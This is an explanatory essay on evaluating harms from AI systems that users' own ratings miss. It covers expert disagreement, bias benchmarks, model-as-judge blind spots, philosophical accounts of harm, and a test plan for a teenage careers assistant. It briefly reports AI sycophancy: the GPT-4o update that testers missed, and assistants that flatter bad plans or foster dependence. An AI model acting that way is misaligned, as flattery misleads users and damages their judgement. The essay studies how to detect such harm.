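A study can also keep following people after they stop using a chatbot. Of the 439 people who answered the second Character.AI survey, 108 had stopped using the app. The researchers kept them in the analysis and recorded their use as zero, and the results were similar without them. The company's own ratings would not have covered any of the 108 after they quit, whether they quit because the app was taking over their evenings or because they had made new friends.

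## Can experts or automated graders detect what users miss?

Following people for weeks takes longer than most companies will wait before a release. A quicker way to find harms that users' ratings miss is to define a harm in advance, write a scoring guide, and have experts or another model apply it to a sample of outputs. The definition matters as much as the graders' expertise. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, for example, had misgivings about the GPT-4o update, but none explicitly identified its sycophancy.

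### From a broad idea to a scoring rule

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) recommends a four-step method from the social sciences, where researchers have long measured things they can't observe directly, such as ideology and democracy.

1. **Systematise:** turn the broad idea into an explicit definition, and decide what observable evidence counts.
2. **Operationalise:** build the instrument, which includes the scoring guide, the people or software that will apply it, and the rule for combining their answers.
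3. **Apply:** use the instrument on a sample of outputs.
4. **Interrogate:** check whether the results mean what they are supposed to mean.

Their main example is text that demeans social groups. "Demeaning" could cover any group and many kinds of insult, so they choose three groups: women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They define demeaning text as having dehumanising or offensive associations, or otherwise threatening people's sense of security or dignity. Two annotators could still read that definition very differently, so an output's score is the number of times it uses specific patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease.

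Suppose a chatbot writes, "Workers over 50 are dinosaurs. Like old printers, they cost more to maintain every year." This scores 2, for one comparison with an animal and one with an object. If the chatbot instead advises a manager to replace an older employee with "someone who has more energy", it scores 0, though the employee might find that more demeaning. The rule also gives a comparison with a disease the same weight as one with a dinosaur. But anyone who dislikes these results can see which part of the rule to change, whereas a user's score of 2 out of 5 doesn't show how the user arrived at it.

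Separating the definition of a harm from the tool that measures it also lets more people contribute. Someone with a disability can argue about which phrases are demeaning without knowing how the software counts them.

### Checking the rule

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes seven aspects of construct validity, and Wallach and colleagues apply them to the demeaning-text rule. A colleague might notice that the list of patterns leaves out common slurs. People with disabilities might point out that it also leaves out descriptions of them as "inspirational". The team should check that the scores differ from those of a test for hostile text, because text can be hostile without demeaning a group. It should also consider how the company will use the scores, because blocking every high-scoring output might prevent a disabled user from getting help writing about insults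 they have received.

One check that Wallach and colleagues propose is testing whether an instrument's scores support the hypothesis that demeaning text is a common source of user complaints. This check would work badly for harm that users don't recognise. An instrument that correctly found a great deal of demeaning text that users had overlooked would fail it, because users wouldn't have complained about that text.

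### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Experts applying a guide should at least agree with each other. Inter-rater reliability is how far different judges agree when they score the same items, and simple percentages can exaggerate it. Suppose two experts each read the same 100 chatbot replies, and each calls 90 safe and 10 unsafe. They agree on 84, but both flag only two of the same replies as unsafe, and each flags eight that the other considers safe. Two people who picked their 10 unsafe replies at random would agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). The experts are only 2 points above chance out of a possible 18, which gives a score of 0.11 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

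Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested whether psychiatrists agree when they score AI replies about mental health, where mistakes can be fatal. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with mental health problems and collected 90 replies each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, practised with the scoring guide together for 90 minutes. They then separately scored all 360 replies on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model had written each one. Two scales covered the severity and likelihood of harm. The others covered correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical encouragement, and boundaries (how clearly the reply explained the limits of an AI).

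The main measure was the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies rather than between the judges. Researchers often treat anything below 0.40 as poor. For a single psychiatrist's scores, the ICC ranged from 0.09 for boundaries to 0.30 for active listening. It was 0.19 for the severity of harm and 0.16 for its likelihood.

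The ICC can be low even when judges' scores are close. The psychiatrists' scores typically differed from their shared average by only about half a point. If most of the replies were of similar quality, even these small differences would have been enough to produce a low ICC. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on some of the most dangerous subjects, hallucinations and suicidal thoughts (0.60 points), but only modestly more than about those on ADHD (0.46), where they disagreed least.

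The disagreement about boundaries was much larger. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a 4. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement on which 0 is chance, was −0.20. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one judge scored high, others scored low, but alpha can also fall below 0 because one judge is stricter. If one judge gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though they hadn't ranked any replies in opposite orders.

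In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said that to score highly, a reply had to state that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts had different but coherent principles: one prioritised avoiding direct harm, one cared most about whether the user would keep seeking help, and one emphasised the user's culture and circumstances.

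The interviews explain the boundaries scores well. The harm scores are harder to interpret because Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every scale but later treat the strict psychiatrist's averages of about 4.7 as signs of serious concern. If 5 was best, the psychiatrist who was strictest about boundaries considered the replies nearly harmless. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so we don't know how consistent each one's scoring was. No users rated the replies, so the study can't show whether the psychiatrists noticed harms that users would have missed.

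### What averaging hides

Companies usually average the scores when experts disagree. Averaging works if the experts share a standard and make random mistakes, but not if they have different standards. For example, one expert might want every reply to recommend professional help, while another wants every reply to disclose that it comes from an AI.

| Reply | Expert who wants a referral | Expert who wants a disclosure | Average |
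|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a professional, no disclosure | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Discloses that it is an AI, no referral | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Vaguely hints at both | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All three replies get the same average rating, although both experts consider the third mediocre and disagree sharply about the other two. A model trained on these averages would learn a standard that neither expert holds.

Adding experts would make their average rating more reliable, but any two of them would still disagree as much as before. If a single judge's reliability is *r*, the reliability of an average of *k* judges is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). In the psychiatrists' study, *r* was 0.27 across all the scales, which gives a reliability of 0.53 for the average of three. The average of ten similar psychiatrists would have a reliability of 0.79, which is excellent by the same convention.

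Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help, because one expert would have to give up their principles. They suggest asking experts to state their approach before scoring and keeping the different approaches separate in the data. For boundaries, a company could also replace the five-point scale with two questions, asking whether the reply discloses that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. The experts would probably agree on the answers. The company would then have to decide openly which of the two to require, instead of averaging the experts' scores. Empathy would be harder to break down this way.

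### What bias metrics count

Automated metrics avoid disagreements between judges by applying the same rule every time, but two metrics with the same name may follow different rules. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, describe three kinds that examine a model's outputs:

- **Distribution-based metrics** count how often outputs link neutral words to a group, such as "engineer" to "he".
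- **Classifier-based metrics** change the group in a prompt and use a second model to compare the outputs, for example for how positive they are.
- **Lexicon-based metrics** count words from a list of offensive or harmful terms.

A biography that praises a disabled woman as "inspirational" would pass a lexicon test, and a classifier might count the praise in its favour.

Other metrics use the probabilities that a model assigns to sentences. Two widely used benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, pair a stereotypical sentence with a version that goes against the stereotype, such as "It was his wife's duty to wash the dishes" and the same sentence about a husband. A model counts as biased if it assigns the stereotypical version a higher probability in more than half of the pairs. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) tested older language models on the gender stereotypes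 in both benchmarks. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.33, which was not statistically significant.

StereoSet mostly contained stereotypes about personality, while CrowS-Pairs mostly contained ones about behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.45 after Zakizadeh and Pilehvar corrected faulty sentences, and to 0.67 after they also balanced the kinds of stereotype. Many of the models were altered versions of the same few originals, so the exact figures may not apply to current chatbots. But the improvement suggests that much of the disagreement came from differences in what the benchmarks counted as a gender stereotype. Wallach and colleagues point out that neither benchmark had a precise definition, so crowdworkers had to decide, for example, whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype.

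A test's wording and scoring formula can also change the result. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) found in *The Missing Minimal Pair* that expressing the same stereotype with a different attribute can produce logically inconsistent preferences. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) uses a score that measures how lopsided a model's choices are over ten repetitions. A model that picks the stereotype all ten times scores 1, as does a model that rejects it all ten times. A model that chose at random would average about 0.25, because ten random choices rarely split evenly.

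A bias metric may also measure something other than bias. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks. One benchmark, BBQ, includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might say "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. According to the paper, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for recent commercial models. A company could therefore improve its published bias score by making its model better at logic, even if the model still wrote stereotyped biographies.

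Weak correlations alone do not prove that a bias test is invalid, since a model can be fair about race and unfair about gender. But Desai and colleagues found that a benchmark's race and gender scores were more similar to each other than to another benchmark's scores for the same group. A test's design seemed to affect the rankings more than the kind of bias it was meant to detect did.

### How automated graders inherit blind spots

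A language model can judge thousands of outputs against a written guide. Researchers usually validate its judgments by measuring how well they agree with people's. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, object that the human scores may not be valid themselves, often because the instructions were vague. They also cite evidence that models tend to use their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and confuse separate criteria such as fluency and relevance.

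A company that chooses the judge that agrees most with human labellers can end up with the worse judge. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs contain a subtle harm, and the labellers notice 20 of the 100 and raise no false alarms. A judge that copies the labellers agrees with them on every output but misses 80 harms. A judge that flags exactly the 100 harmful outputs agrees with them on only 92% of outputs.

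Comparing a judge with other automated measures has the same weakness. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with an unvalidated measure can create a false sense of security. In their example, two tools that predict reoffending may agree because both count arrests instead of crimes, so both miss crimes that lead to no arrest. When predicting how similar two benchmarks' rankings would be, Desai and colleagues found it more useful to know whether both used a model as the judge than whether both were meant to measure the same thing.

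*Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) compared a judge, Llama 3.1 70B, with two other methods of measuring bias. All three used the same list of nationalities and the same five models, one of which was the judge itself. Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ, second according to the judge, and third on a test of whether the tone of its answers changed with the nationality in the prompt. With only five models, some differences in ranking could be due to chance. In a separate test on gender, the judge passed the answer "They are competitive" to a question about why men are obsessed with sports. It failed a longer answer that attributed the obsession to historical, social, cultural and psychological factors. Berrayana and colleagues suggest that the word "obsession" may have caused the fail, although both answers accept the stereotype in the question.

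Judges can also have blind spots. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) tested model judges in 23 languages and found that they were more lenient in languages with fewer resources for training AI. When GPT-4.1-mini judged a set of safety items using the same passing mark for every language, its pass rates differed by up to 20 percentage points between languages. It was most lenient in Hindi, and English was among the languages in which it was strictest. A company that validated this judge only against English-speaking experts would not discover the problem.

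An automated judge can find harms that users overlook, because it can check every output for something users were never asked about. Agreement with ordinary raters can't show that it finds these harms, so it must be tested on cases where someone has established the harm by other means, such as by checking a summary against the original article or having the people depicted in an image check it.

### Why practitioners build their own tests

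Practitioners who evaluate AI systems often reject the published instruments. All 12 whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed in 2024 had decided against at least one because it did not suit their needs, and five had found none they could use. No more than two of them used any one instrument.

Some instruments did not define the harm clearly or contained mislabelled examples. Others were too general for a particular product. For example, a dataset of racial stereotypes may have little to do with what a workplace assistant writes, so several practitioners created tests from their own company's data. Half of the practitioners were uncomfortable using public benchmarks because a model's training data might have included the answers. Even a trustworthy score could be hard to use. One practitioner said that "you end up with a number" and then have to decide when it becomes a problem.

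Practical obstacles ruled out some instruments that might have worked. Companies could not send customers' data to outside tools or use datasets with unsuitable licences, and staff had little time to search for alternatives. One organisation wanted about 30 test cases that its system must pass after every change, rather than a benchmark of thousands of questions. Some practitioners gave low priority to measuring harms they did not know how to fix, which could leave a company with no evidence that it needed a fix.

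None of the 12 interviewees reported rejecting an instrument for giving inconsistent results. Harvey and colleagues suspect that most instruments had already failed on validity or relevance before anyone checked their consistency. The interviews can't show how common these problems are. The researchers emailed 73 practitioners they did not know but interviewed only one of them, and people who had struggled with the instruments may have been more willing to talk.

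### Which impacts developers and outsiders evaluate

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) examined 186 reports that developers had published with new models and 248 sources published after release, mostly by outsiders. It scored each on how fully it described evaluations in seven areas: bias and representational harm, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, and 3 meant enough detail to understand the results properly.

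Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap arises because the researchers searched for outside studies of each impact, but scored every developer's report on all seven areas, including those it never mentioned. The comparison therefore shows that outsiders who study an impact usually describe their work well, but it doesn't show that they study every model. Outsiders mostly examined well-known American and Chinese models. They also need the developer's help to learn some things, such as who labelled the data and under what conditions, which only 8% of developers' reports mentioned.

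Developers' reporting on bias has declined, though unevenly. The average score fell from 0.87 for models released in the second quarter of 2024 to 0.32 for those released a year later, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter, which included only 11 models. Meta described its bias evaluations thoroughly for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the most recent release in the study. An employee of one developer told the researchers that, given the political climate, bias was "something we downplay". Others said companies pay more attention to toxic content because it threatens their reputation.

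The survey leaves out effects that depend on how people use a model, such as changes in trust, so it does not show how often developers test for dependence or distorted beliefs. Reuel and colleagues scored how fully a report described an evaluation, not whether the evaluation was valid, so a developer could get full marks for bias by describing its model's BBQ accuracy in detail.

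## Can an output harm people who do not object to it?

Anyone who writes a scoring guide for harm has to decide whether an output can harm someone who is content with it. Both the answer and what an evaluator should measure depend on what harm is.

### Feelings, effects and equal standing

Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, discuss a conversation in which a user asks ChatGPT to name famous soccer stars. The first three names in the answer are Lionel Messi, Cristiano Ronaldo and Neymar. Suppose the user is a girl who plays soccer and likes the answer.

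If harm means feeling hurt, the answer did not harm her. An evaluator who takes this view asks people how an output made them feel. *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) calls the negative feelings that people report "experiential harm".

If harm means a change in what people believe or do, a stereotyped answer may harm a woman without her noticing, for example by making her less likely to picture herself as a professional. To find out whether it does, an evaluator has to compare people who saw such answers with similar people who didn't. Wang and colleagues use the term "pragmatic harm" for measurable changes in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards a stereotyped group.

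If harm means a denial of equal standing, a reader's reaction doesn't determine whether an answer is harmful. Answers about a sport that regularly leave women out may present female players as second-rate, whatever any reader feels or comes to believe. An evaluator using this definition has to examine the pattern of answers and the position of women in the sport.

Chien and Danks surveyed definitions of representational harm and found that nearly all referred to observable behaviour, such as discrimination or derogatory language. They argue that behaviour is only a symptom. In one of their examples, an algorithm classes someone as a credit risk but still rates them suitable for a loan. The applicant gets the money but may think less of themselves because of the label. Chien and Danks would therefore broaden the definition to include changes in people's thoughts and feelings that could lead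 to harm.

Psychologists already have questionnaires that measure some of these changes. Chien and Danks suggest the Social Phobia Inventory for people who become anxious about confirming a stereotype, and the Decision Regret Scale for people who consider fewer options in life. A person can report anxiety on a questionnaire without knowing what caused it, so an experiment could detect a harm that nobody had blamed on the system.

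The definition still does not specify which changes are harmful. Someone who learns from a set of pictures that few pilots are women has changed a belief, but the new belief is correct. Chien and Danks accept that some unflattering associations are permissible. A system that depicts less-educated people as less creditworthy may be describing the economy accurately, and that information could help governments design better policies.

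They also warn against surveying users after every interaction, which would annoy people and produce biased samples. Companies may have to infer changes in people's thinking from changes in their behaviour. Some effects will be too small to matter for one person but large for a group. If a chatbot's usual responses lowered the chance that a woman applied for a certain kind of job by 0.1 percentage points, she would never notice, but among ten million women there would be 10,000 fewer applicants.

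### Harm as a denial of equal standing

*From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* defends the account based on equal standing, using the work of the political philosopher Nancy Fraser. Fraser holds that a just society lets all adults "interact with one another as peers", which she calls parity of participation. This requires that people have enough money and other resources to take part, and that no entrenched norms devalue people like them. Her example of someone who has the resources but is still devalued is a black Wall Street banker who can't get a taxi to stop.

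On this account, an accurate picture can do harm. The paper cites an analysis of image searches that mostly returned men for "doctors" and women for "nurses". The results roughly matched the US workforce but arguably reinforced an association that gives women lower status. Inaccuracy alone doesn't establish harm, because a mistake about a group is unjust only if it contributes to the group's lower standing.

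The paper acknowledges reasonable arguments against showing a more equal mix than exists in reality, including the risk that people will stop trusting the system. It argues that the public should settle such questions through debate, because no metric can settle them. For example, an audit can establish that an image generator draws nearly all nurses as women, but not whether this lowers women's standing.

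This makes the account hard for a company to use. It is most convincing when the output is itself an insult, as when an image-tagging system labels a photograph of a person from a particular racial group as an animal. We can tell that this treats someone as less than human without studying its effects on viewers. The claim that pictures of nurses keep women's status low is partly about effects, so it needs some of the same evidence as the account based on beliefs and behaviour.

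### Errors that felt worse but changed little

Wang and colleagues tested for both experiential and pragmatic harm, using mistakes in photo search. A search for "oven" might return photographs with no oven in them that show women, which reinforces a stereotype, or men, which violates it. A search for "bowl" that wrongly returns photographs of women is a neutral mistake.

To look for pragmatic harm, the researchers randomly assigned 600 people to see one of the three kinds of error. Participants imagined that they were searching the photos on their own phone. Each page had eight photographs, five correct and three wrong. The neutral page and the stereotype-reinforcing page differed only in the search word. They could use the same photographs because every picture with an oven also had a bowl in it. The researchers also ran a version with hair dryers and toothbrushes.

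Participants then answered questions about their beliefs, such as who uses ovens more, who tends to be the homemaker, and how warm and competent women are. Other questions measured attitudes, including respect, pity and benevolent sexism. To measure behaviour, the researchers asked participants to write tags and captions for new pictures, since online workers often produce the labels that developers use to train AI systems. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found none of the differences they had predicted.

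To measure experiential harm, the study asked 100 other people to rate from 0 to 9 how personally harmful they found each kind of error. A larger study asked 300 people to rate, on the same scale, how much errors involving 60 objects made them feel upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed. The table shows the differences in points.

| Comparison | Everyone | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing minus neutral, 100 people | +0.62 | +1.06 | +0.18 (not significant) |
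| Reinforcing minus violating, 100 people | +0.28 (not significant) | +0.73 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Reinforcing minus neutral, 300 people | +0.50 | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| Reinforcing minus violating, 300 people | −0.04 (not significant) | +0.25 | −0.34 |

Errors that reinforced stereotypes felt worse than neutral errors, especially to women, but the difference was at most about one point on a ten-point scale. An evaluator would have found this harm by measuring feelings, but not by measuring beliefs, attitudes or behaviour.

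The lack of pragmatic harm is weaker evidence than it may seem. With about 200 people in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 standard deviations or more. The threshold would be higher if the researchers analysed ovens and hair dryers separately. Participants had also known the stereotype about women and kitchens all their lives, so three more photographs could do little to strengthen it. And the page marked each wrong photograph "Not in image", a cue to disregard the association that people don't get when they ask an image generator for a picture of a nurse.

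A brief exposure can show whether one page of results has a sizeable immediate effect, but not what hundreds of pages do over several years or whether a stereotype would have faded if the pages had been different. Wang and colleagues describe their experiment as a conservative test and think long-term observational studies would be better suited to finding pragmatic harm.

The results on feelings also have limitations. The researchers pointed out the errors to participants, as a news story might, and asked how harmful they were. A user who scrolls past the same error may feel nothing. Some participants were also asked how harmful the errors were to society, and their answers correlated extremely closely with those about personal harm, so some people may have been reporting that they disapproved of an error rather than that it had hurt them.

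### When felt harm is a poor guide

In the larger study, men rated errors that violated stereotypes as worse than errors that reinforced them. To look for the reason, Wang and colleagues ran an analysis they had not planned, separating 13 objects that people wear, such as lipstick and football helmets, from 27 that they don't, such as trucks and wine glasses.

For objects that people don't wear, women found the stereotype-reinforcing errors worse by 0.49 points, and men saw no real difference. For wearable objects, the published coefficients imply that both men and women found the stereotype-violating errors worse, men by almost a full point and women by about 0.2 points. For example, men were more upset when the system wrongly detected lipstick on a man than when it wrongly detected lipstick on a woman.

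If a company tried to minimise hurt feelings, the errors it treated as worse would depend on the gender mix of its users. If 70% were men, the average from the larger study would be 0.3 × 0.25 − 0.7 × 0.34, or about −0.16, so stereotype-violating errors would look worse. If 70% were women, the average would be about +0.07, and stereotype-reinforcing errors would look worse. With mostly male users, the company might adjust its system to take particular care not to associate men with lipstick, which would enforce the gender norm that a fairness team might have hoped to loosen.

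Wang and colleagues suggest that the men's reactions may reflect anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people, and that developers should give such reactions less weight. The researchers did not measure either motive. Some men may instead have felt mocked by the error, a complaint that deserves more sympathy.

On Fraser's account, a claim fails if granting it would lower somebody else's standing, so complaints can be sorted without guessing at motives. White supremacists may sincerely feel degraded by living alongside people of other races, but their claim fails because satisfying it would mean subordinating those people. The same test applies within a group, so a religious minority can't demand recognition for practices that make its women unequal. A demand that software never associate men with make-up might fail too, if meeting it would mark men who wear make-up as shameful.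 But if a man objects that the system mislabelled his own photograph, his claim would pass because he is asking only for a correct label.

### Adaptive preferences

Men who object to the lipstick error show that people can feel harmed by an output that an evaluator might consider harmless. Philosophers have also argued that people can be badly off without feeling it.

*Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) starts from the fable of a hungry fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If satisfying wants is all that matters, keeping the fox from the grapes does it no harm, because it no longer wants them. But it stopped wanting them only because it couldn't have them. Elster uses the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people have adjusted to what is possible for them, and asks why these should decide what is just. The adjustment relieves the discomfort of wanting something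 out of reach. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* (LibreTexts) explains that, on Elster's account, the adjustment is not conscious, so the fox couldn't report it in a survey.

Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, applies the idea to women's lives. She defends a list of central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do and be, and argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. In one example, poor women in India did not protest about their living conditions until a consciousness-raising programme reached them. They then demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. Because their discontent had risen sharply, satisfaction surveys before and after the programme would have made it look like a failure.

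People who have never seen an AI image generator draw anyone like them may similarly stop expecting it to, and then rate its pictures as good. This is conjecture, since Richter and colleagues recorded which gender proportions people wanted to see but not how they came to want them.

Some philosophers argue that the women in the village example never preferred dirty water, but put up with it because they didn't know anything better was available. Once they knew, they acted on the preferences they already had, so on this reading their desires didn't need correcting. The distinction matters to an evaluator because a lack of information is easier to establish than a distorted desire, and easier to fix without claiming to know better than the person concerned.

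### Harms without a name

People can also suffer from something without being able to say what it is. Fricker's *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation* (2006) describes one form of this, called hermeneutical injustice. It occurs when a society lacks the concepts some people need to make sense of their own experience, because their group has had little part in shaping the concepts the society shares.

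Fricker's main example is Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the 1970s. A professor repeatedly made sexual advances to her, and she eventually left her job. When she had to explain why to an official, she couldn't make the experience understood, because no common term for it existed. Women who met to organise a public protest then came up with the term "sexual harassment". In another example, Wendy Sanford blamed herself for what we now call postnatal depression until she heard other women describe it.

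Unlike Elster's fox, neither woman was content. Wood knew that something was wrong, and Sanford felt bad but misidentified the cause. A mood questionnaire might have detected both women's distress, although a complaint form with fixed categories would have missed it. Even the mood questionnaire would detect no distress in the fox. Hermeneutical injustice therefore better supports the claim that people can't report some harms than the claim that they can't feel them.

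Missing concepts also matter for feedback on AI. The nonbinary interviewee who described a generator's pictures as "women-lite" had to invent a name for the problem, and no thumbs-down menu would have listed it. In *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance* (2016), Fricker discusses how epistemic injustice can keep people ignorant. If a company's feedback menu lacks a category for a problem, the company gets no complaints in that category and may conclude that the category isn't needed.

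### The case against overruling people

When an output draws no objections, evaluators may be tempted to argue that people stay silent only because they have adapted to the harm or lack the words to describe it. But evaluators are often more educated than the people they assess and have political views of their own. If they can count contentment as evidence of harm, they can find harm in any output that offends their values.

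Researchers studying stereotypes have made a related mistake by relying on an intuition that was not widely shared. They counted it as stereotyping when a system wrongly detected keyboards in photographs of men. Wang and colleagues asked 80 Americans about 80 everyday objects, and most of those asked considered 13 of them, including handbags and trucks, stereotypical of men or women. Nobody considered 18 of the other objects, including keyboards, stereotypical.

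When people don't object to an output, that is usually weak evidence that it did no harm, since some harmed people do complain. Their silence would be evidence of harm only if people were more likely to stay silent when an output harms them than when it doesn't. An evaluator might argue, for example, that the link between men and keyboards is so familiar that nobody notices it any more. But if the evaluator would also have counted people recognising the stereotype as evidence for it, no survey could count against the claim. An evaluator who treats silence as evidence of harm needs independent evidence, such as a measured change in beliefs.

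An adaptive preference isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who couldn't afford to study medicine may become a nurse, come to love the work and be glad of how things turned out. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences that philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of public opinion, described a woman who endures domestic violence. Respondents often thought that she had adapted to her situation, and tended to see her attitudes as rational, free and a reflection of who she was. This shows that people can see a choice as reasonable in bad circumstances and still see the circumstances as bad, but it doesn't prove that she was unharmed.

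Overruling people can wrong them too. Besides hermeneutical injustice, Fricker describes testimonial injustice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* explains that this happens when prejudice leads a listener to give too little credit to what someone says. An evaluator who assumes that women in a traditional community can't judge pictures of their own lives may be committing this injustice. So Fricker's work gives reasons both to look beyond what people say and to be careful about dismissing it.

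The objection is strongest when the person who approves of an output is also the one it supposedly harms, such as a user who enjoys a flattering chatbot. Protecting that user from the chatbot is paternalism, because it overrides the user's choice for their own good. But someone who makes a stereotyped slide deck can't waive the audience's interests by approving of it, so a company that protects the audience isn't being paternalistic towards the maker. The company still needs evidence that the deck harms the audience.

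### What people would accept if they knew more

A compromise is to ask what people would endorse if they were informed. On this standard, an output that someone accepts still harms them if they would object once they understood how it was affecting them. This leaves the judgement to the people affected, and evaluators can test a claim of harm by showing them the whole pattern of outputs, its measured effects and the available alternatives, then asking again. If people still approve, the evaluators have lost their main reason for saying that those people were harmed without realising it.

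*In defense of adaptive preferences* uses a related test, which separates worthwhile adaptive preferences from irrational ones by how the person appraises them. The contented nurse's preferences would pass this test, but the women in Nussbaum's example protested when they learned more, so they would not have endorsed their earlier acceptance of bad conditions. The standard would also distinguish the two cases without requiring an evaluator to decide which life is better.

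It works less well when the information comes with a point of view. The programme in Nussbaum's example taught an idea of how people ought to live as well as facts about water. An evaluator who describes a chatbot's replies as "validation that may damage your judgement" will get more objections than one who calls them "supportive replies that usually take your side". Both descriptions could be true, and neither is obviously neutral.

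People may also fail to apply what they know. In the experiments by Röttger and colleagues, a general warning had no clear effect on writers who were approving paragraphs that exaggerated their politics. We cannot apply the standard to those writers until someone shows them how readers judged their own paragraphs.

A harder problem arises when the output has changed the person whose endorsement counts. Suppose someone who values a wide circle of friends spends a year talking mostly to a companion chatbot, and comes to prefer it. With full information about what would happen, they would have objected at the start, but with the same information they approve at the end. More information therefore can't settle which judgment should take priority. Giving priority to the earlier one would also condemn a good teacher who changed a student's values, while giving it to the later one would approve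 of any influence strong enough to win the person's approval.

Telling people the facts also doesn't give them a concept they lack. Carmita Wood could have known every fact about the professor's conduct and similar cases elsewhere and still had no word for what they had in common. Hearing other women's accounts helped because the women worked out an interpretation together. An evaluator who briefs people one at a time and records their answers could miss harms that a group discussion would reveal.

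Finally, informed people can endorse outputs that harm others. A man may understand the effects of gender norms and still want software that never puts lipstick on men. His informed opinion is good evidence about what is good for him, but it can't settle how the software should treat men who wear lipstick. Those men need a say too, and if informed people in both groups still disagree, someone has to decide whose claim is compatible with treating everyone as equals.

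## How would a team test for harms that users do not report?

Suppose a company is building a careers assistant for people aged 13 to 17. A teenager names a job or an interest, and the assistant draws people doing that work, talks about how to get into it, and writes a summary of the teenager's plans for a school careers adviser. In early trials, teenagers rate it 4.5 out of 5. Before release, the team wants to know which harms those ratings might have missed.

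The team first has to write down the harms it suspects and why each would count as harm. For example, it might decide that the assistant harms a girl if its pictures lead her to rule out engineering, even if she likes the pictures and never notices their effect. If the team waits until it has results, it will be tempted to define harm in a way that lets its product pass.

### A test plan for the careers assistant

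For each suspected harm, the team decides what to examine (one output, many outputs or a person over time), who judges it, what to compare it with and which outcome to measure.

| Suspected harm | What to examine | Who judges | Comparison | Outcome | What user ratings are kept for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures stereotype who does a job | 200 pictures per career | Trained labellers | A standard chosen in advance | Share of each group in each career | Ugly or garbled pictures |
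| Pictures leave out disabled workers or misrepresent them | Single pictures and whole sets | Disabled people who do these jobs | Their description of a good picture | Share of pictures that meet their criteria | Whether a picture was useful |
| Advice depends on gender or background | Many pairs of conversations that differ in one detail | Graders who cannot see that detail | The other conversation in the pair | Difference in the careers suggested | Irrelevant suggestions |
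| The summary misrepresents the teenager | Many summaries | Advisers who do not know which texts had AI help | A summary the teenager wrote beforehand | Gap between advisers' impressions and the teenager's own answers | Plain errors, such as the wrong school subject |
| The assistant flatters bad plans | Single conversations | Careers advisers with a scoring guide | The same plan, described as a friend's | How often the assistant mentions a serious obstacle | Tone and clarity |
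| Teenagers consider fewer careers or stop asking people for advice | The same teenagers over three months | Teenagers, through questionnaires | A random group using an ordinary careers website | Careers considered, and talks with adults about plans | Enjoyment |
| The assistant responds dangerously to a teenager in distress | At least 3,000 conversations | Clinicians | A written safety standard | Confirmed cases | Nothing; a separate button is for urgent reports |

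A team could count who appears in the pictures, which is a distribution-level audit, and ask disabled workers what the pictures mean to them, which is a form of thick evaluation. It would need blind readers to test the summaries and a longitudinal trial to test for changes in teenagers' ambitions. That trial should measure more than mood, because Kirk and colleagues found that friendlier chatbots briefly improved people's mood without improving their well-being.

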